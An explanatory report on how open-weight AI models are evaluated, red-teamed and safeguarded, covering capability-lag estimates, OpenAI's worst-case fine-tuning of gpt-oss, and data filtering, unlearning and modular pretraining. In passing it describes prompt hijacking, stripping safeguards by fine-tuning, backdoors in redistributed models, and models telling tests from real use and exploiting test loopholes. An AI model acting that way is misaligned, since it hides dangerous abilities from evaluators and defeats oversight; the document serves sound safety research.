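In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months in general capability since January, or 8 points on its index, which is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index is less precise than this suggests, since the uncertainty interval around Kimi K2.6's score alone spans nearly 11 points. However, models may share much of that uncertainty, and if they do, the gap between two models is more reliable than either score.

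In July, AISI compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones and estimated that the open models lag by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On AISI's 70 short tasks, with five attempts per task, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", a simulated network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks five months after that model's release. On the simulated network, however, it did worse than a second-rank closed model seven months older, so its lag there was probably longer than 4 to 7 months. AISI cautions that the results cover only cyber ability and support no conclusions about anything else. The results also don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed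 models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

CAISI has evaluated a series of Chinese open-weight models, most recently K3. The joint evaluation of K3 reports scores well below those of the best closed models but does not give a lag in months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as capable in cyber as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found an overall lag of about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In November 2025, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

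CAISI's evaluations call for some caution because it is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. When CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek came out in 2025, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying it showed that "American AI dominates". AISI used its own tasks and put GLM-5.2's cyber ability at the same level as CAISI did, which lends some support to CAISI's result.

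CAISI combines benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model from the models' successes and failures, so models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on one scale. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance of success to about 91%. The method can't make up for missing data, so K3's place on the cyber scale, which rests on ExploitBench alone, is much less certain than the others.

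| Estimate | Open models compared | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, in Digital Watch, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | about 8 months |
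| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open models | General | 3 months |

The figures show no clear trend. Epoch's general estimate rose from 3 months to 4, while AISI's cyber estimate fell. Interconnects, a newsletter whose author champions open models, argues that talk of their catching up is overblown and that the gap is holding steady at about 6 months. The estimates also depend on which open model and benchmarks the testers choose.

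Even an accurately measured lag can hide a large difference in ability. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on AISI's short tasks, but closed models had improved sharply in those four months. The lag may also be longer for models that most people can run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a separate estimate, from August 2025, that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year.

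### How scores mislead

The simplest problem is saturation, when every good model scores close to 100% and the benchmark no longer separates them. CAISI gave five models the same 30 advanced high school mathematics problems, and all scored between 97% and 100%. On another public set, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Mythos Preview 95%. But on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. Mythos Preview has also practically saturated two well-known cyber benchmarks, Cybench and CyberGym, according to jc-aiwiki (2026), a summary of Epoch's work.

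Saturation matters for thresholds because easy tests are useful mainly for ruling out danger. If a model fails basic questions about viruses, testers can stop there. Once models pass those questions, testers need harder and slower tests to tell whether the models are dangerous.

Contamination means that test problems or their solutions were in the training data, so the model may be reproducing answers it could not have worked out. Z.AI described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on an uncontaminated benchmark of its own. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and by 36 on PortBench, which is private. The larger gap doesn't prove contamination, since PortBench is also harder and leaves more room for differences to show. Private tests avoid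 contamination, but outsiders have to trust the institute that runs them.

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt that Z.AI recommended. A larger token budget can matter far more. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, agentlab-fun's summary of research on cyber tasks, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when researchers reran its failed tasks with up to 10 million tokens. AISI says it probably underestimated open models slightly because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

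Testing models with equal token limits also doesn't account for differences in price. AISI estimates that one full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs wouldn't help if DeepSeek always got stuck at the same step, but they could make a large difference on tasks it sometimes completes.

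The scoring rule can change whether open-weight or closed models score higher. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) rescored a multi-stage security benchmark. On the first stage, the typical open-weight model had originally scored 0.63 out of 1 and the typical closed model 0.43. Under the new scoring, the open-weight score stayed at 0.63 and the closed score rose to 0.70. Smaller changes between reports can also mislead. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench in early July, while the joint evaluation of K3 gave the same model 24%. Comparing K3's 32% with the older figure would therefore overstate its lead over GLM-5.2.

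The most serious limitation for open-weight models is that testers usually examine only the version the developer released. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, as a user would, but didn't test versions with the built-in safeguards removed. Further training can also make a model more capable than its test score indicates. Z.AI announced the stronger GLM-5.3 in August, two months after CAISI and AISI could first test GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.AI as saying that the new model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and owes every gain to further training. Z.AI did that training itself, but publishing the weights lets others attempt it. Testers who want an upper estimate of a model's capabilities have to modify it themselves, as a hostile user might.

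Finally, models may behave differently when tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

Tests are better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing that it lacks one. A model that completes an attack has the ability, but when a model fails, the testers may have prompted it badly, spent too little or chosen the wrong tasks. Zhang cites David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that tests can establish that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. That same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons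 of mass destruction.

Developers of closed and open-weight models have different options when a test is inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. A company that publishes its weights mostly has to choose between withholding the model and accepting the uncertainty.

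### What developers publish

Most developers of open-weight models publish little about the tests they run before release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices largely suit closed models, and they propose four approaches for open-weight ones. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 and found that one met all four, while most met none. Voluntary practice therefore falls far short of what the researchers consider proportionate, though a developer that met none of their standards may still have done some testing.

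GLM-5.2 is an example. Z.AI published coding results but, according to CAISI, none for cyber ability, for safeguards, or for resistance to hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document take control of a model. CAISI then tested all three, but its report is dated 22 days after the release. Outsiders did much of the public safety testing for other major releases in 2026 as well:

| Model | Release | Outside tests |
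|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | CAISI, 1 May: general ability; AISI, July: cyber |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | CAISI, 8 July: general ability, cyber, hijacking, safeguards; AISI, July: cyber |
| Kimi K3 | Unveiled 16 July, weights 27 July | UK AISI / CAISI, 23 July: cyber |
| GLM-5.3 | Announced 14 August, weights later | Epoch AI, 16 October: cyber |

Of these, only the K3 results came out before the model's weights. They covered one danger, and the testers called them preliminary. An institute can test an open-weight model thoroughly once it has the weights, but by then they are public. To test earlier, it needs the developer's cooperation or must use the developer's own service, which may limit what it can test.

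Z.AI was more cautious with GLM-5.3. It claimed strong cyber performance when it announced the model. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company held back the weights while it completed safety work. By mid-October, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. On 29 October, Epoch reported that in a test the model had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. It built them from the code for security fixes, which Firefox's developers publish before the finished update reaches users.

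## Red teaming a model that others can modify

Capability tests use fixed tasks, whereas red teamers change their approach as they learn what works. Red teaming a closed model simulates real attacks fairly well, because testers and attackers face the same model behind the same service. It is a less reliable guide for an open-weight model, because the red team attacks one version and soon after release other people will be running modified versions that nobody has tested.

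### Attackers, access, budget and success

The result of a red-team exercise depends on who attacks, what access they have, how much time and money they can spend, and what counts as a success. A developer's statement that its red team found nothing means little without these details. The attackers are often specialists. Zhang describes exercises in which experts in a dangerous field check how well a model plans new experiments, whether it can tell a good idea from a poor one, and how useful it is as a laboratory assistant. Some developers also pay outsiders bounties for the flaws they find. Access can mean the public chat window, a version of the model without its outer filters, or the weights. The rule for success might allow five attempts at each task or a hundred, and Zhang points out that the right number depends on how much time and money the imagined attacker has.

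Even a well-described exercise that finds no failures is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If a model refuses all 300 attempts to get a harmful answer, testers can say with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than about 1% of attempts. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is about 1%. At a 1% failure rate, 100,000 such requests would produce about 1,000 harmful answers. To lower the limit to 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

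This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but attackers don't work that way. An attacker who gets half an answer builds on it, and once somebody finds wording that works, everyone else can copy it. The failure rate could then quickly jump from under 1% to nearly 100%. The testers' own prompts may also be too similar. If all 300 are variations on the same few ideas, the model may refuse them all for the same reason, and the test provides much less evidence than 300 independent attempts would.

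More importantly, the 1% limit applies only to the version that the testers attacked. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI modified its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b (gpt-oss for short), before release. On a set of long-answer questions about biological threats, the version trained to follow OpenAI's safety policies scored zero because it always refused. After OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing and gave it further training in biology, it scored above 20%, the approximate level of human experts. A red team that tested only the first version could honestly have reported that the model was no help.

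Tse and colleagues advise developers to consider a range of modified versions rather than a single model. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. If so, tests of the released version become less informative as open-weight models get larger.

### The worst-case fine-tuning test

Evaluators can address this risk by producing the dangerous version themselves before anyone else can. In a worst-case fine-tuning test, they define an adversary, including its skill, data and budget, and then modify the model as that adversary would. They have to do this in a secure setting because a successful test produces the model they are worried about. OpenAI kept the weights of its modified versions private and published only a general account of how it made them.

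The evaluators train the model to stop refusing and to get better at the dangerous activity itself. They measure its abilities before and after each change to tell whether it is refusing to help or is unable to. Finally, they compare the result with a capability threshold and with models already available, which raises the familiar problem of choosing a baseline.

Tse and colleagues regard simulated tampering as a necessary step before an open-weight release. They say that ordinary tests of a model's answers give only a lower bound on its worst-case behaviour, while simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound. The second claim is too strong, because a fine-tuning test shows only what one team managed to get out of the model, and a more skilled or better-funded team might get more. The test raises the lower bound, often by a lot, but doesn't establish a maximum.

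### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the best-known test of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. It had postponed the release in July for more safety testing, according to CFG. Wallace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, say there was little earlier work on open-weight releases to draw on.

OpenAI imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. This adversary could do a lot of further training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI acted as the adversary, using its own best training methods. It tested biology and cybersecurity, but left out AI self-improvement because the model was far below the threshold in that area and a little more training was unlikely to bring it up to that level.

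The threshold was the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its own closed model o3, which it had judged below High, and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

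For the biology arm, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web while it worked and gave it specialised material. This included extra practice at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, because early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind experts there. The following results combine the study with OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025):

| Biology test | Expert level | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
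|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% (a strong individual expert), 80% (the experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below |

The fine-tuned model did worse than o3 on every test but one. On practical know-how, Wallace and colleagues found it one point ahead of o3, while the model card, which covers the final release version, shows o3 ahead. A difference that small is probably noise.

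SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests and found that the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on average. It scored roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, the leading open-weight model when SecureBio began. After Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, OpenAI added them to its own comparisons and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss, which no longer looked like a significant advance. If OpenAI had released the same model a few weeks earlier, its measured marginal risk would have been larger.

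The cybersecurity training produced much smaller gains. OpenAI trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve hidden text. It kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. Scores on those rose slightly, but within the margin of error. According to the model card, the trained version scored three percentage points below o3. On five simulated networks, no model completed any scenario without hints.

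Wallace and colleagues plausibly argue that removing refusals didn't improve the model's performance on the cyber tasks because the original model had never refused them. They attribute its failures mostly to general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach, which training on security exercises did little to fix. Web access didn't help much either. The trained model made no attempt to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful by browsing in only 4%.

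They also estimated, from the pattern of successes, that a model allowed to keep retrying would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Their formula accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes, so each further attempt adds less. A well-funded group privately searching published code for flaws might be able to make hundreds of attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

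OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing what was available. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the other open-weight models, so it compared the worst case for gpt-oss with the ordinary performance of its competitors. This tends to overstate the marginal risk of gpt-oss, since an attacker could have improved the other models too. It also means that nobody measured how dangerous those models could become.

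Less than a year after the cyber result, Kimi K3 completed its attack on a simulated corporate network without any hostile fine-tuning. The networks were different, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but no one can now assume that open-weight models fail such exercises. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and said that developers should consider total risk as well as the risk each release adds.

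### What the outside reviewers could check

Three outside parties reviewed OpenAI's method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They read an early draft of the study and non-public details of the training data, and had a one-hour session with the researchers. Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as urgent.

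The review led OpenAI to improve the test, for example by adding training data on protocol errors and building a new test from protocols that were not available online. METR (2025) also reports that an earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimated performance, and that OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version.

But OpenAI would consider only recommendations from the review that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so OpenAI had to approve METR's public account of the review. METR removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

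METR's main remaining concern was the threshold. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology, but it did not disclose them or explain its reasoning for them. The claim that gpt-oss is no better than o3 is much less reassuring if o3 is not really below High. But o3 had already exceeded the expert level on three of four biology tests, falling short only on ProtocolQA, which involves finding errors in protocols. Outsiders could not tell why that shortfall was enough to place o3 below High.

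CFG's broader criticism is that OpenAI measured itself against a changing target, under its own internal framework and without external oversight. The claim about oversight is a bit unfair given the three reviews, but the reviewers could only advise. OpenAI chose the adversary, set the threshold, decided which recommendations to accept and made the decision to publish.

### Choosing the adversary

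The choice of adversary can decide the result, because almost any model passes if the imagined attacker is weak enough. OpenAI's adversary was fairly strong, but METR notes that the test excluded one route to danger. A biology start-up with more resources than that adversary might do major retraining for legitimate reasons and publish the new weights, which somebody else could then misuse.

Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four groups. Ordinary users run the model without changing it. Skilled developers can fine-tune it on modest hardware with public tools. Professional teams can retrain it more fully and build larger systems around it. Well-resourced actors have the expertise, private data and computing power of a model developer. A developer can't choose which groups get the weights, and one group can modify the model for another.

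A good test therefore needs to specify both who modifies the model and who uses it afterwards. OpenAI's test did this to some extent. Its threshold concerned novices, but the modifications were those of an expert team with a large budget, which is a sensible combination for open weights. The test didn't show how much a novice could accomplish with the modified model, because the model answered the questions by itself. An uplift study with the modified version would be more informative, but slow and expensive, and it would mean giving participants a model deliberately made dangerous.

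Zhang provides scales that make such choices explicit. The levels for money run from under $1,000 to more than $10 million, and those for time run from less than a day to more than six months. Technical skill ranges from writing prompts through changing weights directly to inventing methods that nobody thought possible. OpenAI's adversary is at the second-highest level for money and at least that level for skill. Wallace and colleagues do not specify how many people it had or how long they could work, even though six months might achieve much more than a week.

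Most developers describe attackers less precisely than OpenAI did in this study. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve companies and collected every description of an attacker. Magic, an American start-up, was unusually precise about cyberattacks, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars of computing power. Others referred to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and some described no attacker at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published no such descriptions, even though they have the least control over who uses their models.

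Zhang compares an attacker profile to the plan that medical researchers register before a trial. If a developer has to publish the profile before testing starts, it can't quietly settle on a weaker attacker after seeing the scores. Publishing the profile doesn't guarantee that the developer chose the right attacker, but it lets outsiders dispute the choice. They can also tell when two developers who both claim to have tested for biological misuse assumed quite different attackers.

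### Access for auditors, and the lack of successors

An outside auditor can't verify a worst-case result through a chat window. Tse and colleagues say that auditors of open-weight systems need full access to the weights and the model's internal states. They should test the effects of fine-tuning and of other changes users make, such as compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware or merging it with another. They should also repeat the affected tests whenever the training data or methods, tools or form of release change significantly.

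The reviewers of gpt-oss had less access than this. SecureBio tested the fine-tuned model, but METR reviewed the methodology using documents and test transcripts. METR could judge whether OpenAI's approach was sound, but not whether a different team would have drawn stronger capabilities from the same model. To find out, an auditor would need the weights before release, a lot of computing power and a secure place to keep the modified model. Government institutes are the obvious candidates, but they would need the developer's permission or a law requiring access.

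No other major developer is publicly known to have repeated OpenAI's test on a model that it then released, though a company could have done so without disclosing it. Z.AI comes closest to endorsing the practice, because it co-wrote the framework that calls such tests necessary. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners examined its GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before wider access began. This was more cautious than most releases, but examining a model is different from training it to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI's test remains the only prominent public example, and OpenAI mostly sells closed models and could delay a release without much harm to its business.

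### Red teaming by the public

Once a model's weights are public, anyone can attack it without asking permission. The signatories of the July letter count this as an advantage of openness, and they are partly right. Tse and colleagues point out that public release lets researchers, regulators, civil society and the companies that build on the model test it. These testers can use the same tools as real attackers and examine uses that the developer didn't plan for. For example, OpenAI recommends its ordinary gpt-oss models for chat, but the networking company Cisco tested the gpt-oss-safeguard models in conversation because anyone who downloads them can use them that way.

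Public testers also find problems that developers don't want to hear about. In May 2026, the Financial Times and the safety group Alice showed how easily outsiders could remove the safeguards from open models by Meta and Google, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

People who find a serious software flaw usually tell the maker privately and give it time to prepare a fix before they publish. Alice did not notify Meta or Google before sharing its findings with the newspaper. It is unclear how much difference notice would have made. Notice is useful mainly when the maker can fix the flaw, and Google described the removal of safeguards as a known challenge for all open models.

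A tester who finds a fault in a popular modified version of an open-weight model may not know whom to report it to. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several countries. Anyone involved can introduce harmful behaviour, including a backdoor, which is a hidden instruction that changes what the model does when a particular trigger appears. The tester may not know whether the fault came from the original developer or from someone who modified the model later. Reports are more likely to reach the right person if the developer names a contact and whoever modifies the model records which version they started from.

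Testers also have to consider the law. Someone who attacks a closed model through its service may breach the terms of use and lose their account. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law. But companies can still sue, and it is less clear how the policy applies to testing a chatbot for dangerous answers rather than for security flaws. Some researchers have therefore asked developers for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and report what they find.

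Open weights remove a good deal of this risk. Testers run the model on their own computers, so they don't need an account that the developer could close or access to anyone else's system. They still have to follow the licence, and some material, such as sexual images of children, is illegal to produce in many countries even for a test. An explicit promise from the developer would also give some reassurance to testers who want to publish embarrassing results.

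Finding and reporting a flaw is useful only if someone can act on it. Tse and colleagues point out that a corrected open-weight model helps only where other people choose to adopt it. A company that has fine-tuned the old weights usually has to repeat that work on the new ones and test the result again. If hundreds of products depend on the same model, the flaw may survive in some of them for years.

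Whether users install a corrected version of a model depends on whom the flaw hurts. A bank that learns its model is easy to hijack has good reason to install it, but someone who wants the model's help with an attack will keep the old version.

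## Safeguards built into the weights

If a test shows that a model has a dangerous capability, the developer can withhold the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls this a potentially strong defence. A developer that still wants to publish has to change the model itself, because the filters, account checks and monitoring that protect a closed model stay on the developer's servers.

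Users can switch off a filter published with the weights, so it won't stop a determined attacker. The UK AI Security Institute still considers such filters useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and companies can build them into their own products. Only changes to the weights come with every copy, and Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo even those. At best, developers can hope to make misuse require considerably more resources.

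Developers have four main ways to build safeguards into a model's weights. They can filter dangerous material out of the training data, remove knowledge after training, train the model to resist tampering, or confine risky knowledge to a part of the model that they can delete. Filtering happens before the main training run, so a developer who discovers a danger in a finished model would have to retrain it from the start to use this method. Methods that work on a finished model are much cheaper, but the safeguards they add have so far been much easier to undo.

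### Filtering the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first phase of training, when it learns from an enormous amount of text. If that text contains nothing about making viruses more dangerous, an attacker who removes the model's refusals still has to teach it that knowledge.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this idea in *Deep Ignorance*, a collaboration between the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of keywords, which a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on biological threats. More than 90% of documents pass without further checks. A small classifier then reads the flagged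 documents and separates the dangerous material from ordinary biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document flagged by the keywords, including a lot of harmless biology. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. A model can score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading showed no apparent loss.

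The researchers then fine-tuned the models on papers about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps (updates to the weights) and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, as an innocent user might do, didn't bring back the filtered knowledge either, but it quickly undid the safeguards added after training.

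Filtering does not stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a paper's abstract next to each question, the filtered models answered well. They point out that a person who can find the paper could also read it without a model, so the extra help may be small. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts are better than novices at finding answers on the web, and the same may be true of models that know a field. They know of no direct test of this on large models. In the O'Brien study, one of the safeguards added after training made the models worse at using supplied text, but no defence held up against fine-tuning and supplied text together.

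O'Brien and colleagues list other limits. Their models were weaker than other open models of the same size and were not trained as chatbots, and the results depend on multiple-choice questions and the team's own attacks. They also tried to strengthen the filtering by adding documents with false information about biological threats, but found no convincing benefit. Some of the false documents raised the models' scores, perhaps because the models learned enough of the vocabulary from them to guess well.

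### Stronger and weaker results in 2026

Filtering out whole documents is imprecise because a model can learn from short passages in the documents that remain. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and tried to remove medical knowledge, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving biology. Token filtering preserved more biology than document filtering for the same loss of medicine, and the effect grew with the size of the model. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth.

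The factor of 7,000 describes how little medicine the model learned, not how hard it would be to teach it medicine afterwards. Rathi and Radford found token filtering about ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as a leading method of removing knowledge after training. Models trained with token filtering also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, which answers the reasonable worry that a model has to understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it.

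Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) reported a less encouraging result in October, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. These models learn from protein sequences instead of text, and biologists use them to predict, for example, what a mutation will do. Developers usually publish the weights, and at least two, those of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, have left viral data out of training as a safeguard. The researchers trained models with up to 3 billion weights and found that filtering made them worse at viral proteins, as intended, with little change on others. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and cost less than 80 dollars in computing time even for the largest model.

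Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one run of the attack in *Deep Ignorance* costs about 50 dollars if the attacker already has suitable text. They treat 10,000 steps as the amount needed to recover the lost knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues present that number as the most their models withstood, so full recovery might cost more, but it would still be cheap. They say that anyone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at very little extra cost.

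Filtering can also fail outright. Casper and colleagues note that the filter OpenAI applied to gpt-oss was ineffective, and that developers publish too little about their filters to allow precise comparisons.

### Removing knowledge and training for resistance

Unlearning is the removal of knowledge from a finished model. The developer trains the model further on two sets of text, one to forget and one to keep. A method called circuit breaking, for example, scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text and leaves the activity unchanged for everything else. The model then gives useless answers about the forbidden subject. But this kind of training seems to leave most of the underlying knowledge in place and only block access to it, and a little fine-tuning can restore that access.

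Inventors of these methods often report that the methods withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples. But Casper and colleagues say the best last for several hundred steps when other researchers test them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still cited that figure in August 2026. The UK AI Security Institute says a few dozen examples can undo, within minutes, current safeguards added by fine-tuning.

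Developers can train a model to resist tampering by simulating attacks during training and adjusting the weights so that the model stays safe after them. The idea is sensible, but results so far have been poor. O'Brien and colleagues left out one prominent method, TAR, because it was expensive and delicate, and because earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. Casper and colleagues add that each method trains against only a narrow class of attacks, while an attacker can choose any kind.

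Suppressing a capability during pretraining seems to make it harder to restore than unlearning it afterwards. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much fine-tuning each model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. A model with a billion weights needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone, 0.15 million with unlearning added afterwards, and 2.09 million with suppression during pretraining, about 20 times the figure for filtering alone.

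But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of what the model read in pretraining, and every method failed within the range of attacks tested. Knowledge of biology, the neighbouring subject meant to be kept, also suffered some damage, though far less than knowledge of medicine.

### Knowledge in a separate module

The fourth method lets the model learn the dangerous material but controls where in the weights that knowledge is stored. It grew out of *Gradient Routing* (2024), which introduced a way to choose which parts of a network learn from which examples. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used a similar idea to remove small models' knowledge of Spanish or of Wikipedia's biology articles.

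The version that drew attention in July 2026 comes from researchers at AE Studio, an American technology company, and Anthropic. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small module for each risky subject to every layer of the model. When the model trains on virology text, the virology modules are switched on and always learn from it, while the shared weights learn from it only part of the time. The modules for other subjects stay off. When the model trains on general text, the shared weights learn, and a random module is occasionally switched on so that the model works with or without it. After training, the developer deletes the virology modules, which removes most of the specialised knowledge.

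The main experiment used models with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Deleting a subject's module worked about as well as never training the model on that subject. Modules let a developer train one model to serve five groups of customers with different permissions, whereas filtering would require training five.

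This gives developers a commercial reason to use the method, since a company could publish the version without the risky modules and offer the full version to vetted customers. Modules also work better than filtering when the data is badly labeled. Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half the training data and compared each model's knowledge of the removed subjects with that of a model trained on everything. The filtered model's knowledge matched what the full model had learned after 85% of its training. The modular model's matched the 60% point, which is still a good deal of knowledge.

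Dario Amodei mentioned this work in Anthropic's July statement as a possibly promising way to make open-weight models safer. The evidence on durability is thin. Roland and colleagues tested durability with about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, roughly 600 times less than *Deep Ignorance* used, and say that a better-equipped attacker should expect to recover part of the knowledge. They don't know how later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would affect the separation. A developer also has to choose the subjects before training starts, so there will be no module to delete if a test reveals an unexpected danger.

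### How much durability is enough

Researchers measure durability by the effort needed to restore a capability, but they count it in steps, tokens, computing power or money, and they disagree about when a capability is back. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that its makers used to test 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, was a response to this confusion. The published figures are hard to compare:

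| Study | Safeguard and subject | Largest model | Reported durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtering, biological threats | 6.9 billion weights | Resisted up to 305 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Filtering, viral proteins | 3 billion | Restored for 47 to 79 dollars |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtering, medicine | 1 billion | Restored with 0.10 million tokens |
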